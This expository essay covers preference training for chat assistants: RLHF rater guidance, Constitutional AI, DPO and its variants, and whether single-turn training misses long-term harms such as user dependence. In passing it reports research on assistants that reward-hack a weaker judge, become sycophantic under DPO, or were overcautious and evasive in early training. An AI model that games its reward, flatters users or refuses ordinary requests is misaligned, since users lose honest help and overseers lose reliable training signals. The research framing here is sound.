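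In its guidance on helpfulness, Anthropic asked its workers to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help directly, or to draw out information that would help "later on in this conversation". Helping someone with a difficult personal situation might mean showing empathy and understanding. Anthropic also warned workers against rewarding false claims and irrelevant questions.

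Replies A and B both show empathy. A answers directly, which counts in its favour, but a strict rater would mark it down for stating as fact that the partner loves the user, which the assistant can't know. B asks what the user has noticed lately, which a rater could value as a relevant question or see as avoiding an answer. The guidance therefore allows a vote for either reply and is compatible with the seventy-to-thirty split in the example. If B wins, it may well be for its honesty or because its question helps the conversation along.

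The red-teaming instruction barely separates the two replies, since neither is offensive or helps with anything dangerous. Anthropic later suggested to its regular workers that they could treat confident inaccuracy as harmful, which would make A the worse reply, again because of what it claims about the partner. In Safe RLHF, both replies would almost certainly count as safe, so the helpfulness score would decide between them. One of Anthropic's overcautious early policies might have given neither reply and recommended a therapist instead, whether it was the first night or the fortieth.

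Neither instruction covered whether the user would be more or less able to cope without the assistant afterwards, and the helpfulness guidance went no further than the end of the current conversation. Anthropic did say the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, and a good friend would notice that the user was asking the same question for the fortieth time. Workers could interpret "helpful" for themselves, so some may have chosen replies like B for this reason, although a worker who made up the question for a short task had no such history of asking it.

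Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, argue that helpfulness and harmlessness are too narrow for long, emotional conversations, where a refusal can be too cold and simple compliance too eager. They propose five values instead: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental attitude, truthfulness and helpfulness. They draw on counselling research to say that help should support a person's autonomy, which is close to what reply B attempts. But in their training data, each of the five labels still records which of two responses to a single prompt is better.

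## Constitutional AI

In Anthropic's earlier study, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Eight months later, in December 2022, the company published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which replaced crowdworkers' judgements of harm with those of a language model using written principles. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request. They also wanted a training goal that people could read, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels.

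*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* calls its list of principles a constitution, partly to stress that every developer trains an assistant on some set of principles, even if nobody has written them down. The researchers wrote sixteen principles for each of the method's two stages and describe the selection as "fairly ad hoc".

### Critique and revision

The first stage starts from a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. One round goes as follows:

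1. The model answers a red-team prompt. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The program picks one of the sixteen principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for instance by listing anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
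3. The program asks for a rewritten answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking.
4. The program repeats the critique and the revision with newly drawn principles, until it has four revisions.

Anthropic then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions. It used 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had written the rest. To preserve helpfulness, Anthropic added the original model's replies to 135,296 ordinary prompts from crowdworkers.

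The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Even so, the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Large models did about as well when Anthropic skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, while small models did worse. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell.

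### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model then receives a text containing the conversation, one principle and the two replies, labeled (A) and (B). The text ends with "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

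The program takes the feedback model's next-token probabilities for the two letters and scales them to add up to one, so the model doesn't need to write anything. If A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, those numbers become the label. These labels worked much better than a plain win or loss, because the feedback model's probabilities were a reasonably good guide to how often it was right.

Anthropic also tried chain-of-thought labelling, in which the feedback model, here the helpful RLHF model, is told to "think step-by-step" and writes out its reasoning before it chooses. On 438 test comparisons, reasoning made the larger models more accurate, and they approached the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the model usually states which reply is better while reasoning, and then gives that reply a probability close to 1. Policies trained with these labels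 learned to give more extreme replies, so Anthropic limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 between the two replies, compared with 0.41 for a label of 0.6.

The rest is ordinary RLHF. Anthropic trained a preference model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people, then trained the policy using that model's scores as the reward. Constitutional AI therefore avoids human labels only for harmlessness, though it is often described as training without them altogether. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the AI's feedback still depends on a constitution that humans wrote.

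The second stage gave its name to a wider family of methods, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2023 work by Lee and colleagues in which an off-the-shelf language model labelled the pairs directly. It reportedly matched human labels on summarisation and dialogue. In one version, the model scored replies during training, so a separate preference model was unnecessary.

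### What constitutional AI optimises

Constitutional AI changes "the source of preference labels rather than the optimization objective", in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The policy still maximises the preference model's score minus the KL penalty. The difference is in how the score comes about. Each harmlessness comparison uses one randomly drawn principle, so the label that reply A can expect is

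expected label for A = average over the 16 principles of P(feedback model chooses A | conversation, both replies, principle)

The preference model receives only a conversation and a reply, not the principle used to label them, and learns a score that fits the labels from all sixteen principles at once. RLHF averages over raters in the same way. If two principles conflict over some type of reply, the score gap shrinks, and the policy gets no information about why they conflict.

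A constitution can redefine what counts as a good reply, but the feedback model still judges one reply at a time, though it has access to earlier turns. One of the paper's worked examples concerns a parent whose daughter got into a fight at school and is now hiding in her room. A reply that asks the daughter's age ranks above one that merely offers to help, because her age would affect the advice. This judgement sensibly considers where the conversation could go, but the label is complete before the parent answers, so it cannot reflect what the parent does next.

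### The 2022 results

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the models in conversation, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They judged the models trained with AI feedback more harmless than the first-stage model and the RLHF models, including the one trained on human harmlessness labels. The gain in harmlessness did not greatly reduce helpfulness. Chain-of-thought labelling made the resulting model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

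Bai and colleagues call the constitutional model "virtually never evasive", and the samples show the change from the older RLHF model. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the older model replied that it was unable to respond. The constitutional model recommended any career that suited her passions and skills, and listed some.

Some of the constitutional AI model's lead over the RLHF model probably comes from how Anthropic ran the comparison. For these tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The RLHF model was trained on older labels, collected without that instruction, which tended to reward evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the RLHF model's score. A fairer test of AI labels against human ones would have used human labels collected under the new instruction.

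Anthropic also trained a model to predict crowdworkers' ratings of how harmful a conversation was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and used it to score replies to 64 red-team prompts. On this measure, the constitutional models and the RLHF model trained with human harmlessness labels became less harmful during training, while the model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful. The experiment supports the claim that AI labels can replace human ones for this kind of harm, but it is weaker evidence that AI labels are better.

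### The nightly question under two principles

In Anthropic's original set-up, the constitution would hardly have affected the user who asks every night whether their partner still loves them, because the feedback model labelled only replies to red-team prompts. The nightly question is an ordinary request for help, so human raters would have compared the replies, and 70% of them would still have preferred reply A (comfort alone) to reply B (comfort and a question back).

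Suppose a developer sends the question to the feedback model anyway. Under the principle about a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person, both replies are polite and friendly, but B is wiser because in A the assistant vouches for a partner it has never met. Another original principle is to choose the more "friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable" answer, which could easily favour A. Say B gets an average of 45 per cent over all sixteen principles.

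The developer now adds an invented principle about dependence: choose the reply that better helps the user to manage without asking again. B gets 90 per cent under this principle, but the program draws it only one time in seventeen, so B's average rises to just under 48 per cent and A still wins. Two such principles among eighteen produce a tie. With three among nineteen, B leads by 52 to 48. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and with both replies equally likely at the start, that lead would be enough for the optimal policy to choose B more than 98 per cent of the time. The effect of a principle thus depends on how often the program draws it, and readers can't learn that from the text of the constitution.

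The invented principle resembles a real one in *Claude's Constitution*, the list of principles that Anthropic published in 2023 and was then using for its product. A much longer document replaced the list in 2026. The real principle, inspired by rules that DeepMind had written for its Sparrow chatbot, is to choose the reply "least intended to build a relationship with the user". It's not obvious whether this favours A or B. Neither reply claims a bond with the user, but B's question invites a longer conversation.

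Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested how often this principle and 184 others agree with human choices. They had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply each principle to choose between two replies in 1,800 single-turn conversations from existing preference data. The model's choices matched the human ones 57.8 per cent of the time on average. The "Close Caregiving" principle agreed best, at 62.5 per cent. The principle against building a relationship came last, at 51.1 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

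Raters may not mind when an assistant tries to form a relationship, or the principle may not apply to most single replies. Principles about medical and financial advice scored almost as low, and most conversations don't involve either. Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in a principle meant to correct what raters like. But a developer who selected principles by their agreement with human choices, one of the uses that Kyrychenko and colleagues propose, would drop this one first.

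### How the judge interprets the principles

A feedback model can misjudge replies just as a rater can, and training will exploit its errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers. During ordinary training, the reward rose while both the judge's verdicts and the stronger model's answers became less accurate. Training the models to debate reduced the problem. The researchers could detect the decline because the tasks had correct answers, but there is usually no such answer to check against when a feedback model judges harmlessness.

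Vague principles leave more to the interpretation of the model judging responses. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this with law, where courts and agencies have procedures for settling what an unclear rule means. Constitutional AI has no equivalent. A model applying the rule "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or also emotional harm and damage to reputation, and might switch between the two readings.

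To measure the problem, they turned 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution into rules and asked five open models whether replies from real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule about recognising equality and one about wanting only humanity's good, this happened in over 85 per cent of cases. The five rules with the most disagreement also included one against making unsupported assumptions about the user. This measure counts a case as disagreement even if only one of the five models differs, and judging whether a reply complies is a different task from choosing the better of two. Still, the same constitution could produce different assistants depending on which model judges the replies. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly or by its purpose, generally reduced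 disagreement on the five rules tested.

A developer could also write more specific principles. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite extreme, a single general principle. The largest models trained on it became harmless assistants and expressed no interest in things like power, but more detailed constitutions still gave better control over particular harms. Anthropic also reports that an individual principle tended to work less well when it was made much longer and more specific. Together, these findings suggest that a developer worried about dependence should add a short principle on that subject rather than rely on "harmless" to cover it.

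### Over-training and a replication on a small model

When Anthropic trained the policy for too long, its replies became too harsh or full of stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, an over-trained model rejected the idea, then told the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more. Such phrases had presumably earned high scores in some contexts, and the policy had learned to add them nearly everywhere. Each phrase is harmless, even kind, but an assistant that ends every difficult conversation by declaring its care and inviting the user to come back might still encourage the kind of reliance at issue in the nightly question. A preference model that gives high scores to such endings would not detect this.

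Anthropic's main models had 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it critique and revise its replies to harmful questions from Anthropic's data, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. For the second stage, GPT-4o compared pairs of replies, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these comparisons, using DPO in place of PPO.

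| | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a red-teaming test | 71% | 42% |
| Quality of first answers | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Quality of answers to follow-up questions | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The safety gain is large for so little data. Average quality fell by 9.8 per cent, which Zhang attributes to refusals. But first answers got only 3 per cent worse, while answers to follow-up questions got 19 per cent worse, and refusals alone don't obviously explain this difference.

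One possible cause is what Zhang describes as model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train on text generated by models. The final model sometimes ended its reply by wishing the user a great day over and over, which would also clutter the context for the next turn. Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the revisions the model was trained on, and concluded that small models may be unable to improve themselves in this way. The evidence doesn't establish that. If the emojis caused the repetition, removing them from the training data might fix it, and Zhang didn't try this. The second stage also wasn't strictly self-improvement, because it involved GPT-4o.

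### Do agreeable principles reward avoiding friction?

In *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) argue that constitutional AI inherits RLHF's bias toward pleasing people. In their view, a principle that favours a courteous and amiable speaker teaches the model to avoid conflict, because conflict-free replies are the easiest way to score highly. They worry most about adolescents, who need some friction to learn to handle their emotions.

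The principles partly support this. Anthropic used sixteen of them to compare replies in 2022. Five call for a polite, friendly or otherwise pleasant manner, and two more discourage sounding preachy or condescending. Two mention honesty. None includes an instruction to prefer a reply that challenges the user, or mentions the user's independence.

Other parts of the text count against the complaint. Jiao and colleagues replace "wise" with "prudent" when they paraphrase the principle about a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person, but a wise friend will sometimes disagree with you. Another principle names Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as models, neither of whom generally avoided conflict. Two of the principles for the critique stage tell the model to address harmful assumptions in the user's text. The warnings against preachiness were also a response to too much friction. Anthropic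 explains that it added them because trained models had become "judgmental or annoying".

Including a principle about friendliness in a constitution does not reliably make a model friendlier. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the 58 principles of the 2023 constitution, using conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. On the principle favouring friendly answers, the trained model beat the original only 26 per cent of the time. It did best on the principles about avoiding aggression and avoiding medical advice, beating the original about 62 per cent of the time on each. These results may not carry over to a commercial assistant, because the model was small and another copy of Llama-3-8B did the judging.

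The complaint is therefore too broad for constitutional AI, but it does identify a gap. Anthropic wrote principles that have the model push back on prejudice, crime and other harmful content. A worried user who wants to hear that their partner loves them has said nothing objectionable, so only the principles about the model's manner apply.

Jiao and colleagues propose filling the gap with new principles. One would reward replies that separate feelings from facts, and another would favour helping users to solve a problem themselves over "unconditional solace". Both would favour reply B. A feedback model would again compare pairs of replies. The proposal has not yet been tested. The researchers suggest measuring how well young users regulate their emotions before and after using the system, to find out whether it helps them cope better.

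## Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO needs a reward model, a value function and a steady supply of new replies from the policy. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University used a short piece of algebra to derive DPO, a method that needs none of the three.

### From the RLHF optimum to a loss

The algebra starts from the formula for RLHF's optimal policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

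In RLHF the developer has the scores and looks for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and asked which scores would make a given policy the optimal one. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β × ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute, because both models readily give the probability of a finished reply. The second contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same context, and Z(x) depends on the context alone. Subtracting B's score from A's therefore removes it:

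r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β × ln( π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β × ln( π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) )

The nightly question can serve as a check. With a β of 0.5 and both replies equally likely at the start, the optimal policy chooses reply A (comfort alone) 84.5 per cent of the time and reply B (comfort and a question back) 15.5 per cent. A is now 1.69 times as probable as it was, and B 0.31 times. Multiplying the logarithms of these ratios by β gives 0.26 and −0.59. Both values are 0.59 lower than the reward model's scores of 0.85 and 0. This shift equals β × ln Z(x) and is the same for both replies, so the gap between them is still 0.85.

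Rafailov and colleagues call the part that can be computed the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

They put it into the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model:

loss = −ln σ( r̂(x, preferred reply) − r̂(x, rejected reply) )

The DPO loss uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The smaller β is, the more those probabilities must shift to fit the preference data. Each training step needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two existing replies, and the loss takes a few lines of code.

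To see what a step does, it helps to look at the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest:

gradient of loss = −β × w × ( gradient of ln π(preferred | x) − gradient of ln π(rejected | x) )

w = σ( r̂(x, rejected reply) − r̂(x, preferred reply) )

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, while w scales the update. This weight is close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected reply, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 when they strongly favour the preferred reply. The weight matters a good deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises one probability and lowers the other without such a weight, and the resulting model summarised a Reddit post by repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

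### One update on the nightly question

The table gives the loss and weight for a single vote at three stages of training, where β is 0.5 and the only possible replies are A and B.

| Policy's probability of A | Vote for A: loss | Vote for A: weight | Vote for B: loss | Vote for B: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as reference) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 84% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
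| 90% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

At the start every vote has a weight of one half, so seventy votes for A against thirty for B push the policy towards A with a net force of 35 − 15 = 20. Once the policy gives A a probability of 90 per cent, each vote for A has a weight of one quarter and each vote for B three quarters. The forces are then 17.5 and 22.5, so the policy moves back towards B. The forces balance at 21 each when the probability of A is 84 per cent. This is the RLHF optimum for the same β, but DPO reaches it without a reward model.

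The balance depends on the thirty votes for B. Most preference data contain only one vote per pair. If that vote goes to A, no vote for B offsets it, and the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. IPO (identity preference optimisation) addresses this problem. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) addresses a shortage of pairs, since many products record only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply.

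### Where DPO and RLHF part

Rafailov and colleagues prove that their change of variables loses no generality. If the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability, every set of scores corresponds to a policy, apart from a constant for each context that affects neither the votes nor the optimal policy. RLHF and DPO therefore aim at the same policy. But Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that both would need full data coverage and infinite computation to reach it.

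DPO can favour replies that are missing from its preference data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three replies, which fits the nightly question. In the only comparison in the data, A beats B. Reply C, which tells the user to leave their partner, appears in no comparison, and the reference model never produces it. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed, so it reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero. A policy that gives A 10 per cent and C 90 per cent therefore minimises the loss. RLHF's optimal policy would never produce C, because it multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply, and C's is zero.

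The example is extreme, and it works as a proof only if the reference model gives C zero probability. If C had even a tiny probability, some reward model consistent with the votes would make the same strange policy optimal for RLHF too. In practice, the methods differ because PPO generates replies as it trains. When the policy starts to produce C, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO trains on a fixed set of replies that doesn't include C. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight replies, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of a reply that wasn't in the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such replies rare.

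### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the more positive of two continuations as preferred, so the researchers could plot the true score against the KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest score at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, which suggests that PPO's weaker results came from its optimisation as well as from faulty reward models.

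The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's in 58 per cent of cases. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

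For their third task, which they call "single-turn dialogue", Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They tested it on the conversations with one message and one reply. GPT-4 compared the model's reply with the one Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred, and judged only which was "more helpful". DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the workers' preferred replies, and it did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

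This last result provides little evidence about PPO. The researchers found one public model trained with PPO on the same data but could not get it to outperform the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 replies as a stand-in for PPO. The paper also acknowledges that the models in all three tasks were small by the standards of the time.

### DPO against a tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO did badly in such comparisons because researchers had set it up poorly. On introductory programming problems, a standard version of PPO cut the success rate of Code Llama 34B from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. When they rescaled the advantages, used much larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, the success rate reached 44.4 per cent. PPO's results can therefore depend heavily on implementation details that a paper may hardly mention.

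With these settings PPO beat DPO on every task they tried. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap was wider on the Safe RLHF data, where the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to put safety before helpfulness:

| Training | Safe replies | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
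| … then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| … then fine-tuning on the data's safe replies, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated replies | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The helpfulness scores are relative to the model that the Safe RLHF project released. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weak result to a mismatch between the replies in the data and those the model itself would give. Fine-tuning on the data's safe replies reduced the mismatch. Generating new replies with the current model and labelling them with a reward model raised safety to PPO's level but left the policy much less helpful. On difficult competition programming, DPO had a success rate of zero and produced many meaningless snippets, while PPO's success rate was 22.4 per cent.

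Tajwar and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about DPO by examining the methods' components separately. Like PPO, DPO makes worse replies less likely, but in its original form it doesn't sample new replies during training, as PPO does. The researchers added this step, sampling replies from the policy, ranking them with a reward model and applying the DPO loss to the resulting pairs. In experiments where the true reward depended on reply length, this combination learned faster than PPO or ordinary DPO and found better policies.

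They also found that the choice of method mattered mainly when the reference model rarely gave the best replies. When it gave them often, all the methods did about equally well. By that reasoning, PPO and DPO should differ little in how they treat A and B, since both are common replies to a worried user. The difference could be larger for a reply pointing out that the user has asked the same question for forty nights, because an ordinary assistant would seldom produce it.

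### When the preferred reply becomes less probable

Because the DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two replies, it can fall while both probabilities fall. Suppose the policy starts with A and B at 50 per cent each and ends with A at 9 per cent, B at 1 per cent and the other 90 per cent on replies that nobody compared. The ratio is nine to one, so the loss for a vote for A is 0.29, the same as it was at 90 and 10 per cent.

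Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they call it likelihood displacement and produce it in the simplest setting they could devise, where a model reads one statement and answers with a single token whether it agrees. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". According to their theory, if the model represents the two replies in nearly the same way internally, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, and the reply that becomes more likely instead may have the opposite meaning.

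The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They then removed the pairs whose two replies had the most similar internal representations in the model. This prevented the damage and worked better than the usual remedy, which is to add a term to the loss for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

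Displacement doesn't always happen. Tajwar and colleagues saw the probabilities of both replies fall when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one data set, but the preferred reply became more probable when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. They suggest that UltraFeedback's replies differ more because models of unequal ability wrote them. But *DPO-Shift* (2025), which found displacement on both training and test prompts, names UltraFeedback as a source of pairs that are too similar. Developers therefore have to check the probabilities during training rather than rely on a data set's reputation. The nightly pair would be worth checking this way, since A and B both begin by comforting the user and differ only in what follows.

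### Length and style

DPO learns whatever separates preferred from rejected replies, including features that raters or judges reward by habit. Tajwar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that preference labels usually favour much longer replies. The loss adds to the problem because a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer reply has more terms that can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats length bias as a separate research topic. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) addresses this bias and removes the need for a reference model.

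Judges with the same preferences can hide the problem. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they added a request for concision to its instructions for summaries, but not for dialogue. In one of their dialogue samples, a user asks for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement. The reply that the crowdworkers had preferred offers to help the user think it through and asks which points they want to make. The DPO model instead wrote a long paragraph that described African Americans as "the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States" at the time. GPT-4 judged the DPO reply more helpful because it was more detailed. One sample is weak evidence about the average, but the losing reply, like reply B, first asks for the user's own view.

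### Online DPO and current practice

By 2025 researchers had largely settled one part of the dispute with PPO by showing that DPO works considerably better on fresh replies from the model being trained. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model generating the replies was updated to the latest parameters. It also compared DPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several replies to each prompt and uses their average score in place of a value function. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the replies, and the best and worst formed the preference pair for DPO. The win rates below come from a GPT-4 judge on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that corrects for reply length.

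| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.3% |
| DPO on replies generated once, before training | 53.2% |
| DPO with new parameters every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO with new parameters every step | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, DPO on replies generated beforehand raised accuracy from 47.4 to 53.7 per cent, while the methods with fresher replies all reached between 57 and 59 per cent. Updating the generator every ten or even every hundred steps worked nearly as well as updating it at every step, and it is more efficient because the machines can generate replies in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues' results thus support Xu's complaint about fixed data but remove most of the reason to prefer PPO-like methods. On open-ended requests, though, online DPO again needs a reward model and is exposed to that model's errors. The open-ended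 prompts in this study were all first messages from real conversations, so the reward model scored every reply as the first in a chat.

Recent reports on open models place DPO at different stages of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and some of the preference pairs include replies from the institute's own models. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO after reinforcement learning to improve the models' conversation, with a reward model scoring each reply after its written reasoning is removed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026), from a Swiss public project, also reports DPO after reinforcement learning, with online pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture of online and fixed pairs for the 70-billion-parameter model.

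The purpose of the method has widened too. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the successor to OLMo 2, describes preference training as a way to make a model more capable than imitating good answers can. It relies on the idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that a model can learn from two mediocre replies as long as one is clearly worse than the other. That paper describes a training set whose replies were written and judged without any model larger than 3 billion parameters. Models trained on it performed almost as well as those trained with recipes that depend on models such as GPT-4o. This makes preference data cheaper to produce, but the label may then record only which model wrote the reply.

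Such data can teach unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users at each stage of training. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The main DPO data consisted of 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone. One plausible reason is that consistently preferring one model's replies to another's teaches every difference between them, including how readily each agrees with the user. Olmo 3's developers also added 10,000 multi-turn pairs, less than 4 per cent of the total.

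## Single-turn training: what is judged, what is seen and how far ahead it looks

Citing the papers on InstructGPT, constitutional AI and DPO, Manir and Oates (2026) write in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* that such approaches "primarily optimize single-turn helpfulness or harmlessness" and do not explicitly model the relational harms that emerge over many turns. They make this claim in one sentence of an appendix on related work and do not argue for it, since the paper is mainly about a dialogue system meant to support users without making them dependent.

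Seven months later, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google made the case at length in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences that neglects longer-term consequences. In their view, developers who train on such preferences assume that what users like in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them later. For each of four areas of well-being, they contrast an assistant's immediate benefits, which ratings easily capture, with harms that may appear only with sustained use.

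| Area | Immediate value | Possible long-term cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less mental effort and faster work | Weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Relationships | Company, advice and practice for difficult conversations | Withdrawal and less patience with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence and less emotional resilience |
| Identity and agency | Freedom to explore without fear of judgement | Less trust in one's own judgement |

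The user who asks every night whether their partner still loves them belongs in the third row. Denton and colleagues suggest that people with constant access to comfort may become less able to tolerate ambiguity or wait for reassurance. They also see lasting benefits, since rehearsing a difficult conversation with an assistant can make someone more confident in the real one, and companion chatbots seem to help people who already have a moderate social network.

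The paper adds that training is only one of several causes of these effects. It reviews existing research and reports no experiment of its own, and it acknowledges how hard it is to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour. It therefore shows that long-term harms are plausible but doesn't measure how much preference training contributes to them. It also describes current training a little too uniformly. "Immediate satisfaction" describes helpfulness ratings well, but harmlessness labels often favour a reply that the requester would dislike.

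### Four premises

The argument that preference training leaves relational harms largely unmodelled needs four premises:

1. The training signal scores one reply and ignores its later effects.
2. Relational harms do not show in one reply.
3. Approval of a reply does not stand in for the user's longer-term interests.
4. Nothing else in training supplies the missing signal.

The argument depends on all four. If the harm showed in a single reply, a rater could give that reply a lower rating. If approval tracked people's longer-term interests, training for approval would serve those interests without anyone having to look ahead. A gap in preference training would matter much less if another stage of training filled it.

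Published training procedures can settle the first premise, but "single-turn" covers three things: the context the judge sees, the unit that receives a score, and the horizon, which is how far ahead the objective counts consequences. A method can be limited to a single turn in one of these respects and not in the others.

### Many turns seen, one reply judged

At Anthropic in 2022, Bai and colleagues gave the preference model the conversation so far, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens that they later doubled, but trained it to score only the final reply. The policy received a conversation ending with a user message, wrote one reply of at most 128 tokens and got one score. The researchers planned to train policies over several turns, but left this to future work because it requires a second model to write the human's messages. InstructGPT's training episodes also ended after one reply.

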